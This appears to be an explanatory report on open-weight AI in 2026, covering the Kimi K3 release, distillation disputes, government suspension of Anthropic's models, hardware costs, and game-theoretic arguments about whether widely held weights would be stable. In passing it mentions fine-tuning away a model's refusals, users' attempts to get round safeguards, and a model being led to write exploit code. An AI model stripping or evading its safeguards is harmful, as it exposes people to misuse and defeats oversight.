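# Would widely held open-weight AI be stable? Control, balance of power and second-order risks

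## Open weights, paid access and the dispute over them

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model that anyone may download and run on their own hardware. Most people instead use AI through a website or app that sends their questions to a company's computers and returns the answers. Either arrangement can put a very capable system within reach of millions of people, but those who subscribe to a company's service don't hold a copy of the model. In July 2026 a Chinese company released a downloadable model that came close to the best American ones, and executives, officials and writers began to argue publicly about open weights. Their argument raises the harder question of whether a world in which nearly everyone held a copy of a powerful model would last and stay peaceful.

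### Training, running and altering a model

A language model consists of a huge collection of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic on them. The weights start out random. During training, the developer's computers feed the model enormous quantities of text, have it repeatedly predict the next fragment, and adjust the weights slightly each time in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Later rounds reward helpful answers and train the model to refuse certain requests. This expensive process can occupy thousands of specialised chips for months. When it ends, the weights stop changing and are stored in a file.

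Running the model is a separate job. An operator loads the file into the memory of suitable chips, which perform the model's calculations on the user's text and produce an answer fragment by fragment. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training took. The hardware time needed to run a trained model is called inference compute, and the amount available limits how many copies can work at once and for how long.

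Anyone may download Kimi K3, the model that set off the dispute, but very few people can run it at home. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives its size as 2.8 trillion weights in a 1.56-terabyte file, roughly a hundred times the working memory of an ordinary laptop. Its designers divided much of the network into 896 blocks, called experts, and according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, the model effectively uses 16 of them at a time. This reduces the arithmetic but not the storage, because the next fragment of text may need a different 16.

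Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that this takes far less computing than the original training. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its own contracts, and someone else might fine-tune the same model until it no longer refuses any request.

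Capability can also pass from one model to another without anyone having access to the first model's weights. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains a second model on them. Nextgov's *White House accuses Chinese AI developer of IP theft* (2026) describes this as copying a model's inner workings, which is misleading because distillation requires only the model's answers. Companies routinely distil their own large models into small, cheap ones, but they object when rivals do it to them. In February 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese laboratories of opening over 24,000 fraudulent accounts and holding more than 16 million exchanges with its models, according to The Brussels Times' *White House accuses China of clandestinely copying US AI*. If the accusation is right, a company that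 guards its weights closely can still supply the training material for someone else's open-weight model by selling answers.

"Open-weight" does not mean "open-source", though newspapers and executives use the terms interchangeably. Open-source software has a settled definition with ten conditions, one of which forbids a licence to discriminate between fields of use. CSET would reserve "open-source" for models whose licences meet those conditions. Kimi K3 is an example of the difference. If a company sells access to models and, together with its affiliates, takes in more than 20 million dollars over twelve months, K3's licence requires it to reach a separate agreement with the developer, Moonshot AI, before any commercial use. Willison credits Moonshot for never calling the model open source.

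Licences are only part of the difference. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that disclosed how its training data were assembled, which the Open Source Initiative's definition requires, although Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that published its weights, data and training code together. The term "open" is still used inconsistently, and the analyst firm RedMonk (2026) calls a model "fully open" based on its licence alone. The weights matter most to who holds power, because a person who has them can run and alter the model even if the training data are never released.

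### A copy or a subscription

Under paid access, the weights stay on the provider's machines, so the provider can set terms, monitor what customers do and cut them off. A government can also stop all use at once by pressuring the provider. For example, the Fortune reporter Emily Forlini (2026) recalls in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that in June 2026 the Trump administration effectively forced two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market over security concerns. A government could not withdraw open weights this way once thousands of people had downloaded them.

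In return, the subscriber needs no hardware and usually gets the newest capabilities first. Epoch AI, a research institute, finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. This release lag has persisted as open models have improved. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, describes them as in "perpetual catch-up", because closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

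Most users of a model as large as Kimi K3 rent it from a hosting company that has downloaded the weights, which falls between the two arrangements. Within hours of the release, Willison found seven providers offering K3, most at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million fragments of text read and $15 per million written. Like Anthropic's customers, users who rent K3 from a host do not hold the weights, but they can move to a competitor that runs the same model or, with enough money, host it themselves.

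Democratized control would mean that very many people could run and alter a powerful model without anyone's permission, either on their own machines or on rented ones that no single company controls. This is a stronger condition than having an account to use the model. Much of the argument in the summer of 2026 conflated the two.

### The dispute of summer 2026

Beijing-based Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, at first only through its own services, and promised to release the weights by 27 July. Fortune (2026) called it the largest open-weight language model available, well above its Chinese rival DeepSeek V4, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. Washington was divided over what to learn from it. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said that America was "tying itself in knots" over AI while others raced ahead, as Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters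 Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported the next day. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable and, according to Quartz (2026), of acquiring restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand. Kratsios defended "legitimate" distillation and open models generally. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggested that this distinction could let the government act against Chinese companies without restricting all open-weight models. Other reports said officials were considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models.

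The industry responded on 24 July with Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter with 25 signatures, including those of Microsoft, Meta, IBM and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted it in his first post on X. The signatories claim that open weights let universities and small businesses build on advanced models without training their own, that competition keeps the gains of AI out of "a few hands", and that customers who hold a model cannot be locked in to one supplier. On security, they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models leaves the world with a few points at which everything can fail. They ask for more computing power for startups and researchers, shared data and tools for training, and no "premature restrictions".

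The signatories also concede plainly that "Once released, the weights are beyond the original developer's control" and that altered versions are hard to trace. The letter contains no measurements to counter that concession. Its case for security rests largely on an analogy with open-source software, where many readers find and fix mistakes, and it leaves open whether the analogy holds for a model that can itself carry out an attack. The signatories were writing to stop a restriction that seemed imminent, and they do not consider the long-run effects of widespread possession.

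The first list of signatories did not include OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, the three leading sellers of closed models (The Next Web, *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*). Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, but Anthropic never did. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counted 235 names by 2 August, and a day later the tally on Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had passed 270.

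Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on Anthropic's website on 27 July, the day Moonshot put the weights online. He said that Anthropic had never asked for a ban, called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", and argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop criminals. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will have the strongest models, which he said could happen whether or not the weights are published. He asked for tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He accepted the letter's points about access, competition and customer control, but disagreed that broad access necessarily favours defenders. Biology is the field where he most fears it would favour attackers.

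On 10 August Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, published a much more ambitious argument. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* he proposes to make superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human ability, safe by giving it to everybody, so that people and institutions with competing interests check one another. He mainly offers paid or free access, though. Meta would run the agents, provide free versions to billions of people and sell extra computing power by auction. He also promises that Meta will "resume releasing some" open models soon. He proposes a private mode in which even Meta could not see a user's information, which would remove a provider's power to watch its users. Meta would still own the machines, and most people would only have an account.

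Also in August, Scott Alexander, a blogger who has written about AI risk for many years, discussed the issue in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He sees the appeal of open weights more vividly than most of the signatories do. An open-weight model is the only kind a user can truly own, and he thinks that in an economy that runs on AI this could separate "free yeomen" from "corporate serfs". He still thinks the arrangement "probably won't be long-term sustainable". He expects criminals to use open models for hacking, the damage to reach billions of dollars, the public to panic, and the government to ban open weights well before society collapses. He expects AI-assisted bioterrorism to follow a similar course, with a small attack provoking the ban before a large attack becomes possible. He admits that progress might be too quick for a small attack to come first and serve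 as a warning.

No general ban followed that summer. Mozilla wrote in September that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*, the White House still professed strong support for open weights in late November while it considered requiring American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models.

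### Who earns what

Forlini did not believe the lofty language on any side, and observed that everyone who spoke against a ban had a business reason to. Nvidia's is the easiest to see, because it sells the chips that models run on and every organisation that runs its own model is a possible customer. Those customers matter more as OpenAI and Anthropic try to design their own chips. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps* points out that Nvidia has since come to own Hugging Face, the site from which people download Kimi K3 and other open models, and so now has a stake in distribution as well as hardware.

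Some signatories further down the list rent out models made by others. One of them, Fireworks AI, reported in July that its annualised revenue was above a billion dollars, according to Inc. Russia. Replit, which sells programming tools built on models it buys, told Forlini that it would welcome the pressure on prices. Cloud companies such as Amazon, which released its first open-weight model in December, may hope that a free model will bring paying work to their data centres. An analyst cited in UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* thought this was plausible but that the eventual revenue was uncertain. Meta makes most of its money from advertising, so it can afford to give a model away, or to offer a free assistant to billions of people, more easily than a company that depends on subscriptions. An assistant that people consult all day would also hold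 the attention that Meta sells to advertisers. Zuckerberg does not discuss advertising in his essay.

OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models, and a free model of nearly equal quality takes business from them. OpenAI still signed the letter. It had just had to work closely with officials before it could release GPT-5.6 Sol, and Forlini guesses that it feared a government that decides which models a company may offer. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported that Anthropic's refusal to sign led Sacks and others to accuse it of presenting its business interests as safety concerns. Amodei conceded that a ban would shield American companies from competition but said that this had never been his aim. His opposition to a ban counts in his favour, but curbs on chips and distillation would also slow the Chinese laboratories that undercut Anthropic's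 prices. The letter's defence of distillation likewise suits companies that would like to learn from their rivals' models. Moonshot has a commercial interest too, since it sells access to K3 and its licence gives it a say over large hosts that want to do the same.

### The question apart from the ban

Whether governments should ban open releases is a separate question from what would happen if many people held the weights, and people who agree on one often disagree on the other. Alexander expects open weights to fail but thinks their supporters deserve the chance to try. Amodei doubts that open weights favour defence over attack but rejects a ban. Someone could also believe that democratized control would last for generations and still want a particular model withheld, because a durable arrangement can do harm. A ban has drawbacks and loopholes too, so showing that open weights are unstable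 would not show that a ban works better.

Zuckerberg argues that wide possession of AI would check itself, because people with equally capable systems and competing interests would hold one another back. Pessimists reply that a few users will destroy what the rest would have kept, because some weapons need only one willing maker. Others expect power to concentrate again around whoever has the newest model and the most chips, however many people hold the weights of older models. Another possibility is that courts, police forces and governments, which developed when such abilities were scarce, will fail or seize emergency powers before a balance among the holders can form.

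## What a holder of weights controls and a paying customer does not

Control of an AI model consists of several abilities, and an arrangement can grant some and withhold others, though people who argue about the balance of power in AI often treat it as all or nothing. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release, which is whether a developer publishes a component such as the weights, from access, which is whether a particular person has the money, equipment and skill to use it. A closed model available on every phone can therefore be more accessible than a published model that almost nobody has the means to use.

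### Six powers

Someone with the weights on their own machine can run the model without permission, but a paying customer needs an account, which the provider can refuse because of the person's age or country, or close later. Solaiman and colleagues see this control as partly a benefit, because a provider that can block any user can also shut down misuse.

A holder of the weights can keep a model unchanged, so a hospital that tested it in March knows that it is running the same model in November. A provider can change the model behind its service without notice, and a customer who relied on some quirk of the old version can't get it back.

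A holder can also alter a model more easily than a customer can. Some companies sell fine-tuning of their closed models, but they decide which methods to offer. A holder can train the model on anything and can train away its safeguards.

A researcher who has the weights can record the values computed inside the network as it runs and try to trace what led to a particular answer. Customers see the answers and, on some services, the probability the model gave to each token. They often can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter the provider placed in front of it.

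A holder of the weights can run the model on their own machine, where nobody else sees what they type. Anthropic, by contrast, keeps data from customers of its Fable model for 30 days to study attempts to get around the safeguards, and admits that it has lost some goodwill as a result.

Finally, a holder can pass the model on. If a customer shares a password, the provider can still close the account, but a copied file works without depending on the person who copied it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 License* (2026) opens by giving free permission to anyone who obtains a copy. Licences limit what companies do, because a developer can sue a company that breaks one, but they don't give the developer any way to delete copies.

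### Who can stop whom

The clearest test of paid access came in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released two models built on the same network. It offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer, to selected partners for defensive security work. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the country. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered even the company's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter containing the order.

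The order did not apply to Americans, but they lost access to the models too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. Customers lost access whether they had bought it directly or through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud.

A report by Amazon researchers prompted the order. They had got Fable to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic says that every other model it tested could produce the same exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. But by its account, the government's letter did not explain the security concern in any detail, so customers had little basis for judging either side.

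The Commerce Department restored approved American organisations' access to Mythos on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later. Fable returned on 1 July, but Anthropic had changed the service by adding a classifier, a small model that screens requests, to block the technique in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier works in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Blocked requests go to a less capable model, Opus 4.8.

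The settlement also gave the government a closer view of Anthropic's customers. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to report malicious activity and to work with officials on the release of future models, according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the White House had also put pressure on OpenAI, asking it to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few government-approved partners. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objected to the government "picking the customers".

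The government could stop Anthropic, and through Anthropic it could stop hundreds of millions of people from using its model within hours. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, thought the damage would outlast the order, because businesses, especially in Europe, had learned not to depend on an American model for anything essential. Many began to consider open-weight models as a fallback, but Kahn pointed out that the most capable of these are Chinese and that Washington might forbid American companies to use them. A bank would obey such a law even though its copy of the model still worked, but a criminal would ignore it, and the government would have to find him before it could stop him.

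Companies can also cut each other off. In August 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company and the owner of the AI developer xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor, a programming tool that sells access to models from OpenAI and other developers. On 28 August OpenAI gave notice that it would end the arrangement on 12 November and give Cursor none of its future models. It used a clause that let it cancel after a change of owner. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (OpenAI, 2026) justifies this by citing Musk's record, including his admission under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service.

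The decision also had a commercial side, since OpenAI sells its own programming tool. *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), by the market research firm IDC, described the decision as turning access to models into "a competitive instrument". It also noted that developers could keep using supported OpenAI models inside Cursor if they opened their own OpenAI accounts and paid OpenAI directly. OpenAI could therefore stop a rival from selling access to its models and still sell to that rival's customers.

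When the deadline for cutting off Cursor came, OpenAI extended its access without setting a new date. On 2 December it announced a new agreement that gives the tool, by then called Grok Build, the whole GPT-6 family. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) says the deal includes stronger protections over how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the price. OpenAI has not explained its decision, but Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports some speculation, including that OpenAI wanted the revenue before going public.

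The reversal suggests that a provider's power to cut customers off has limits when the customer is large. OpenAI had reason to relent because Cursor's business was worth millions of dollars, far more than an individual subscriber's monthly fee. Still, SpaceX accepted tighter terms to keep the models, and the developers who used them spent three months not knowing whether they would have to switch. Someone who held the weights would not have needed to negotiate to keep using the models.

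People who rent Kimi K3 can change hosts, which Fable's customers could not do in June, but each host sets its own rules. On Nvidia's trial service, for example, Nvidia's terms apply even though Moonshot made the model. A host can also see what its customers ask and close their accounts.

Customers can get more control by renting a machine and running the model themselves than by paying for a model's answers. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish managed hosting, where another company runs the model, from self-hosting, where the user may rent bare machines and load a copy onto them. A self-hoster can fine-tune the model, choose when to update it and move the altered copy elsewhere, but the cloud company can still switch off the machine. A government that wanted to stop most people from using K3 could therefore order the cloud companies to block it instead of pursuing downloaded copies, since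 there are far fewer cloud companies than users. The order would not stop people who own enough hardware to run K3 themselves.

Zuckerberg's private mode, which is meant to keep even Meta from seeing users' information, gives users a different set of powers. He compares it to the encryption in WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, but the comparison is loose because a messaging company only carries scrambled text between phones, while a computer running a model has to work on the readable text. To keep Meta from seeing that text, it would have to stay inside a sealed part of the chip that the machine's owner cannot read, and users would have to trust the chip's maker and the checks on the software.

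If it works, users would have privacy, one of a holder's six powers, but Meta would still control the other five. Meta could replace the model, set the limits on what it will do, raise the price or close the service. An order like the one in June would work just as well, since Meta can turn off a server without reading anyone's messages. Zuckerberg also wants AI companies to help the police identify people who try to misuse their systems, which a company will find hard if it can't see what its users do.

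On the day he published the essay, Meta released the weights of a small model called Muse Glimmer, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) explains that Meta distilled it from its larger Muse model to run on people's own machines. Meta thus offered full control over a small model and an account on its most capable ones. A small model is much easier to hold largely because it needs less memory.

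### The hardware sum

To run at a useful speed, a model needs all its weights in the memory of one or more chips. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the developer's own description of the model, confirms the reported count of 2.8 trillion weights. Developers have usually stored each weight in 16 bits, which would come to 5.6 terabytes, but Moonshot trained this model with 4-bit weights, according to a guide from the chip-rental company Vast.ai, also titled *Kimi K3*. At half a byte each, the weights should take about 1.4 terabytes.

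Willison found that the actual file is 1.56 terabytes. Most of the difference probably comes from the storage format. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so the format gives every group of 32 weights a shared 8-bit scaling number, which raises the average to 4.25 bits per weight, or about 1.49 terabytes. Developers also tend to keep a few sensitive parts of a model at higher precision.

Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory. Ten of them would just hold the theoretical 1.4 terabytes, but the real file needs twelve. Running the model also takes memory for the conversation in progress, and Solaiman and colleagues estimate that this brings the total to about 20% more than the weights need, or 14 cards. They put the price of an H200 at roughly $32,000 in early 2025, so 14 would cost about $450,000. Data-centre servers usually hold eight cards each, and a buyer who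 filled two servers would pay about $510,000 for the cards, before the cost of the servers, electricity and staff. These prices move a lot, and a buyer today might pay noticeably more or less.

The cost of the cards needed to hold the best open-weight model has nearly doubled in about a year and a half, at constant prices. For DeepSeek's V3, one of the strongest open models at the start of 2025, the same calculation gave eight H200s at a total of $256,000.

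Renting is much cheaper for anyone who doesn't use the model constantly. At Moonshot's price of $15 per million fragments written, $450,000 buys 30 billion fragments. A fragment averages about three quarters of an English word, so that is enough for over 200,000 novels. A large company with thousands of agents working all day could use that much and might save money by buying. Individuals wouldn't use nearly enough to save money, so those who wanted their own K3 would be paying mainly for independence.

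Muse Glimmer has 30 billion weights, and Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026) describes versions compressed for home use. At 4 bits each, the weights take 15 gigabytes. The hardware guide *Muse Glimmer 30B* adds almost 3 gigabytes for a fairly short conversation and the surrounding software, and concludes that the model fits on one graphics card with 24 gigabytes, or on an Apple computer with as much memory. Verdict reports that Meta also says one consumer graphics card is enough. Long documents need more memory. By the guide's figures, filling the model's whole window of about 131,000 fragments would take about 6 gigabytes more, which is too much for the 24-gigabyte card.

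K3 is harder to run than Muse Glimmer mainly because it needs over 90 times as much memory. It does only about three and a half times as much arithmetic, because it uses 104 billion of its weights for each fragment of text, while Muse Glimmer uses all 30 billion. Better compression or cheaper memory chips would therefore do more to spread models like K3 than an equal gain in the speed of calculation.

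### Equal weights and unequal power

Two people who hold K3 may still be far from equal. If one owns 16 cards and the other owns 16,000, the second can run a thousand times as many copies at once. In just under nine hours, those copies can do what would take the first person's machine a year, provided the work divides into independent pieces. Searching a large body of code for security flaws divides easily, but a long mathematical proof divides less well because later steps depend on earlier ones.

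More hardware can also produce better answers from the same weights. K3 has low, high and maximum effort settings, and the higher ones use more computation for reasoning before the model answers. A rich user can also have the model attempt a problem hundreds of times and keep the best attempt. Solaiman and colleagues mention systems that combine many calls to a weaker model to match a stronger one, but caution that research has found limits to this. Extra attempts don't help if the model never produces a correct solution or nobody can tell which solution is correct.

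The software that runs the model also matters. Kahn relays a report from a single unnamed source that OpenAI's engineers had more than halved the cost of running its models. If that is true, OpenAI would get over twice as much work from each chip as before, which would give it an advantage over rivals that could not copy the methods. Someone who downloads a model's weights does not get such improvements unless they are published too.

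Zuckerberg accepts this inequality and relies on it. He expects the police and the armed forces to keep criminals in check because they will have more computing power, and so will get more intelligence "from the same models". This is a sensible reply to the fear that everyone will be equally dangerous, but it weakens some of his claims about empowering everybody. Under his planned auction of computing power, those with the most money would generally be able to run the most agents, so a large inequality would remain even if everyone had the same weights.

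### Updates and the next model

A holder's copy also becomes outdated. It contains no information about events after its training, and if someone discovers a flaw, the holder has to find and install a fix. Anthropic could put its new classifier in front of every Fable user on the same day, but Moonshot has no comparable way to reach copies of K3 that people have already downloaded. Holding weights is attractive because the developer can't change the holder's copy, but this also means the developer can't fix it.

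A copy of K3 also doesn't entitle its holder to the next model. A holder can fine-tune K3 for a particular job, but few organisations have the computing power to train a successor. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander recalls that he and others objected in 2016 to OpenAI's original plan to be open because they imagined that anyone with a copy would become a leading laboratory. He finds the present situation less frightening, since holders can use a model but can't improve on it. They therefore depend on a developer to keep publishing, and Zuckerberg's promise to release "some" models leaves Meta free to decide which.

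How far behind this leaves holders depends on what one measures. The broadest figure is Epoch AI's average of four months, published in May 2026. Epoch scores models on a single scale that combines many tests, then counts how long open-weight models take to match a closed model's earlier score. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, looked only at cyber tasks and in July put the lag at four to seven months. Alexander offers about six months as a rule of thumb.

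A single figure for how far open models lag can mislead, because the lag differs by task. In the summer a security firm said that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, had equalled Mythos. Kahn read the evidence more narrowly. GLM-5.2 seemed able to find many of the same software flaws, as other public models could, but he saw no indication that it could combine several flaws into a working attack without human help, which was what made Mythos alarming. The lag had nearly vanished for finding flaws but not for carrying out attacks, the ability that would matter more to someone worried about crime.

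All these comparisons concern the best open-weight models, which most people can't run at home. The wait is longer for people with an ordinary computer. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough to run on one high-end gaming card match the best models of any kind within about a year. The estimate is based on scores on public tests, and the true delay may be longer because developers of small models can train them to do well on those tests.

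These estimates start counting only once outsiders can test a model, but a developer can use it internally before then. A holder four months behind the public frontier is therefore further behind a company that is already using its next model. Zuckerberg says that in this industry even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". Whether the gap will grow is one of the main disputes about where power would end up.

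## What it means for such a distribution to be stable

Scott Alexander doubts that open weights can last, mainly because he expects a government to ban them. Someone else might say the arrangement had failed if criminals kept doing damage that nobody could prevent, or if every copy survived but a company with a newer model could ignore the people who held them. The same event could confirm one of these predictions and refute another, so it matters what "stable" means.

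### Two senses of stability

An arrangement is self-enforcing if no party, alone or with allies, gains by leaving or overturning it. Suppose three equally strong people share a harvest equally. None of them can rob the other two, so nobody gains by acting alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. But the equal division is not self-enforcing, because any two of them can rob the third and raise their own shares from a third to a half.

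An arrangement is resilient if it recovers after a shock, such as an attack, a new model or a change of law. Some self-enforcing arrangements are not resilient. No depositor gains by withdrawing from a bank while the others leave their money in, but a rumour can lead them all to withdraw at once, and the bank may never reopen. A clean park is resilient if cleaners remove the litter every morning, but it isn't self-enforcing, because each visitor saves a little trouble by dropping litter.

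Releasing a model's weights is irreversible once enough people have copied them, but this only determines who has the file. Someone who downloaded Kimi K3 in July 2026 may still have it in 2036. By then, however, one company may own a far stronger model and most of the world's chips, and people with copies of K3 would have lost most of the power those copies once gave them. Paid access is easy to withdraw, as Anthropic's customers learned in June 2026, but it could last for decades if providers and customers both kept benefiting from it.

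A stable arrangement need not be peaceful or good. Two families can keep up a feud for a century because neither can win and neither dares to stop, and a dictatorship can outlast every revolt. Conversely, widely held AI might do a great deal of good for ten years even if the arrangement then collapsed.

### The x-ray glasses

In the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), economist Samuel Hammond offers a thought experiment about a technology that spreads although nobody wants the result. He imagines that everyone can suddenly buy cheap glasses that see through walls and clothes, even in old photographs, and that look like ordinary glasses. A wearer might spot a friend's thyroid cancer early, but nobody would have any privacy. Hammond argues that a spontaneous agreement not to use the glasses would be "unstable" because the choice is a prisoner's dilemma, in which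 each person does better by buying, whatever the others do, but everyone ends up worse off than if nobody had bought.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose you and your neighbour each gain 2 from owning the glasses and lose 3 in privacy if the other owns them. Each cell gives your result, then your neighbour's.

| | Neighbour doesn't buy | Neighbour buys |
|---|---|---|
| **You don't buy** | 0, 0 | −3, 2 |
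| **You buy** | 2, −3 | −1, −1 |

Buying gets you 2 instead of 0 if your neighbour doesn't buy, and −1 instead of −3 if they do. Your neighbour faces the same choice, so you both buy and get −1, although you would both have preferred the 0 you'd get if neither bought.

The problem gets worse with more people. In a town of 10,001, suppose the glasses are worth $100 to each owner, and each owner takes five cents' worth of privacy from every other resident. If everyone buys, each resident gains $100 and loses $500 worth of privacy. But a resident who doesn't buy gives up $100 to spare each neighbour five cents.

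Everyone in the town would be better off if they all gave up the glasses. An alliance to do so would soon collapse, though, because each member would do better by secretly keeping a pair. An alliance threatens an arrangement only if its members can hold one another to the plan, so universal ownership of the glasses is self-enforcing even though it is bad for everybody.

Suppose instead that a neighbour's glasses harm you by only 1, not 3. Both of you still buy, but each of you ends up at +1, which is better than if neither had bought. Someone who saw only the sales figures could not tell this town from the one where buying left everyone worse off. Similarly, millions of downloads of an open-weight model are good evidence that people want a copy for themselves, but not that they are better off when everyone has one.

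Hammond says the glasses are "barely a metaphor" for AI, since software can already work out the position of people's bodies from the WiFi signals in a room. The dilemma arises from uses of AI that expose or endanger other people. Many uses, such as translating a letter with K3, do neither, but anyone who holds the weights is as free to choose the harmful uses as the harmless ones.

He describes three ways a society could respond. One is to adopt new norms, perhaps including nudism, so that people mind less about being seen. Another is to adapt physically, with lead underwear and impenetrable walls. Both leave everyone with the glasses but reduce the 3 in the table, and either could make a bad equilibrium tolerable, though the walls would cost money.

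The remaining response is to ban or tightly regulate the glasses and punish people who break the rules. For a ban to work in the example, the expected punishment has to exceed the 2 that a buyer gains. If inspectors catch one offender in ten, the penalty must exceed 20, and if they catch one in a hundred, it must exceed 200. Since the glasses are almost undetectable, the government would need either very harsh penalties or very intrusive searches by what Hammond calls an "x-ray Leviathan". A file of weights is also easy to hide, but the room full of chips needed to run the largest models is not.

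Hammond does not want to pause AI. He hopes faster work on defensive technology will make adaptation the easiest course. He warns that if dangerous abilities spread before defences do, advocates of open source could bring about the surveillance state they fear.

### Hobbes on equality

The glasses take away only privacy. In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes considered people who have no government and can take one another's lives. He grants that some are stronger or cleverer than others, but says that even the weakest can kill the strongest, by secret plotting or by joining with others. This equality gives everyone some hope of getting what they want, so two people who want the same field become enemies. A farmer who plants it has to expect others to seize it, and whoever seizes it is then in the same danger.

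Fear can start a fight even between people who want only to be left alone. Hobbes thinks the most reasonable way to be safe is "anticipation", which means overpowering others before they can attack. Suppose that attacking first does you 10 units of harm and ends the threat, while being attacked does you 100. Attacking first then means less expected harm if you think there is more than a 10% chance that your neighbour will attack. Your neighbour can do the same calculation, and he has more reason to fear you if he knows you are doing it.

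Hobbes says that people are at war whenever they are known to be willing to fight and have no assurance of peace, even if no one is fighting. He compares war to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. He argues that a person should give up weapons only when others do too, since anyone who disarmed alone would "expose himself to prey". His solution is a common power strong enough to keep everyone in awe.

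Hobbes's argument depends on people being equal in their power to kill. Equal access to weights does not automatically create that equality, because some holders have far more chips than others. If a few servers were enough to help a person cause mass death, a richer holder's advantage would offer little protection. If a few servers were not enough, poorer holders would live under the power of richer ones, and the argument would apply mainly among the rich. How far it applies to AI therefore depends on the minimum hardware needed to do intolerable harm.

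### Repetition, reputation and institutions

The usual reply to Hobbes is that people meet again, remember who cheated them and build institutions to deal with cheats. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs to play the prisoner's dilemma against one another repeatedly. The winner was tit for tat, a very short program that cooperates on the first round and then copies its opponent's last move. Axelrod later found that slightly more forgiving programs do better when players sometimes make mistakes.

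The neighbours with the glasses could cooperate in the same way. Suppose they decide every month whether to wear them, and each expects a 90% chance that the relationship will last another month. They begin by abstaining, but if either catches the other cheating, both wear the glasses from then on. A cheat gains 2 a month until the neighbour notices and loses 1 a month afterwards. If the neighbour always notices at once, the cheat gains 2 and then expects to lose 9, so abstaining is better. Abstaining is still better as long as the neighbour has at least a 22% chance of noticing each month. The longer they expect to remain neighbours, the lower that chance can be. If the chance of another month is 99%, a chance of noticing just above 2% is enough. But if cheating is never noticed, it is better than abstaining however long they expect to live next to each other.

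Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied how people share fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems. An early version of *Covenants With and Without a Sword*, which she wrote with two colleagues, reports that fishers, irrigators and herders have repeatedly made binding commitments, watched one another and punished those who broke their word, without any outside authority. The title is a reply to Hobbes, who thought that agreements were worth little without a sword to enforce them.

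Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested this in a laboratory. Eight players divided tokens between an investment with a fixed return and a shared resource that yielded less for everyone when they overused it. Some groups could talk, some could fine one another, and some could do both. Groups did best when they could agree on a plan and fine members who broke it. Fines without discussion helped much less, because players spent so much of their gains punishing one another.

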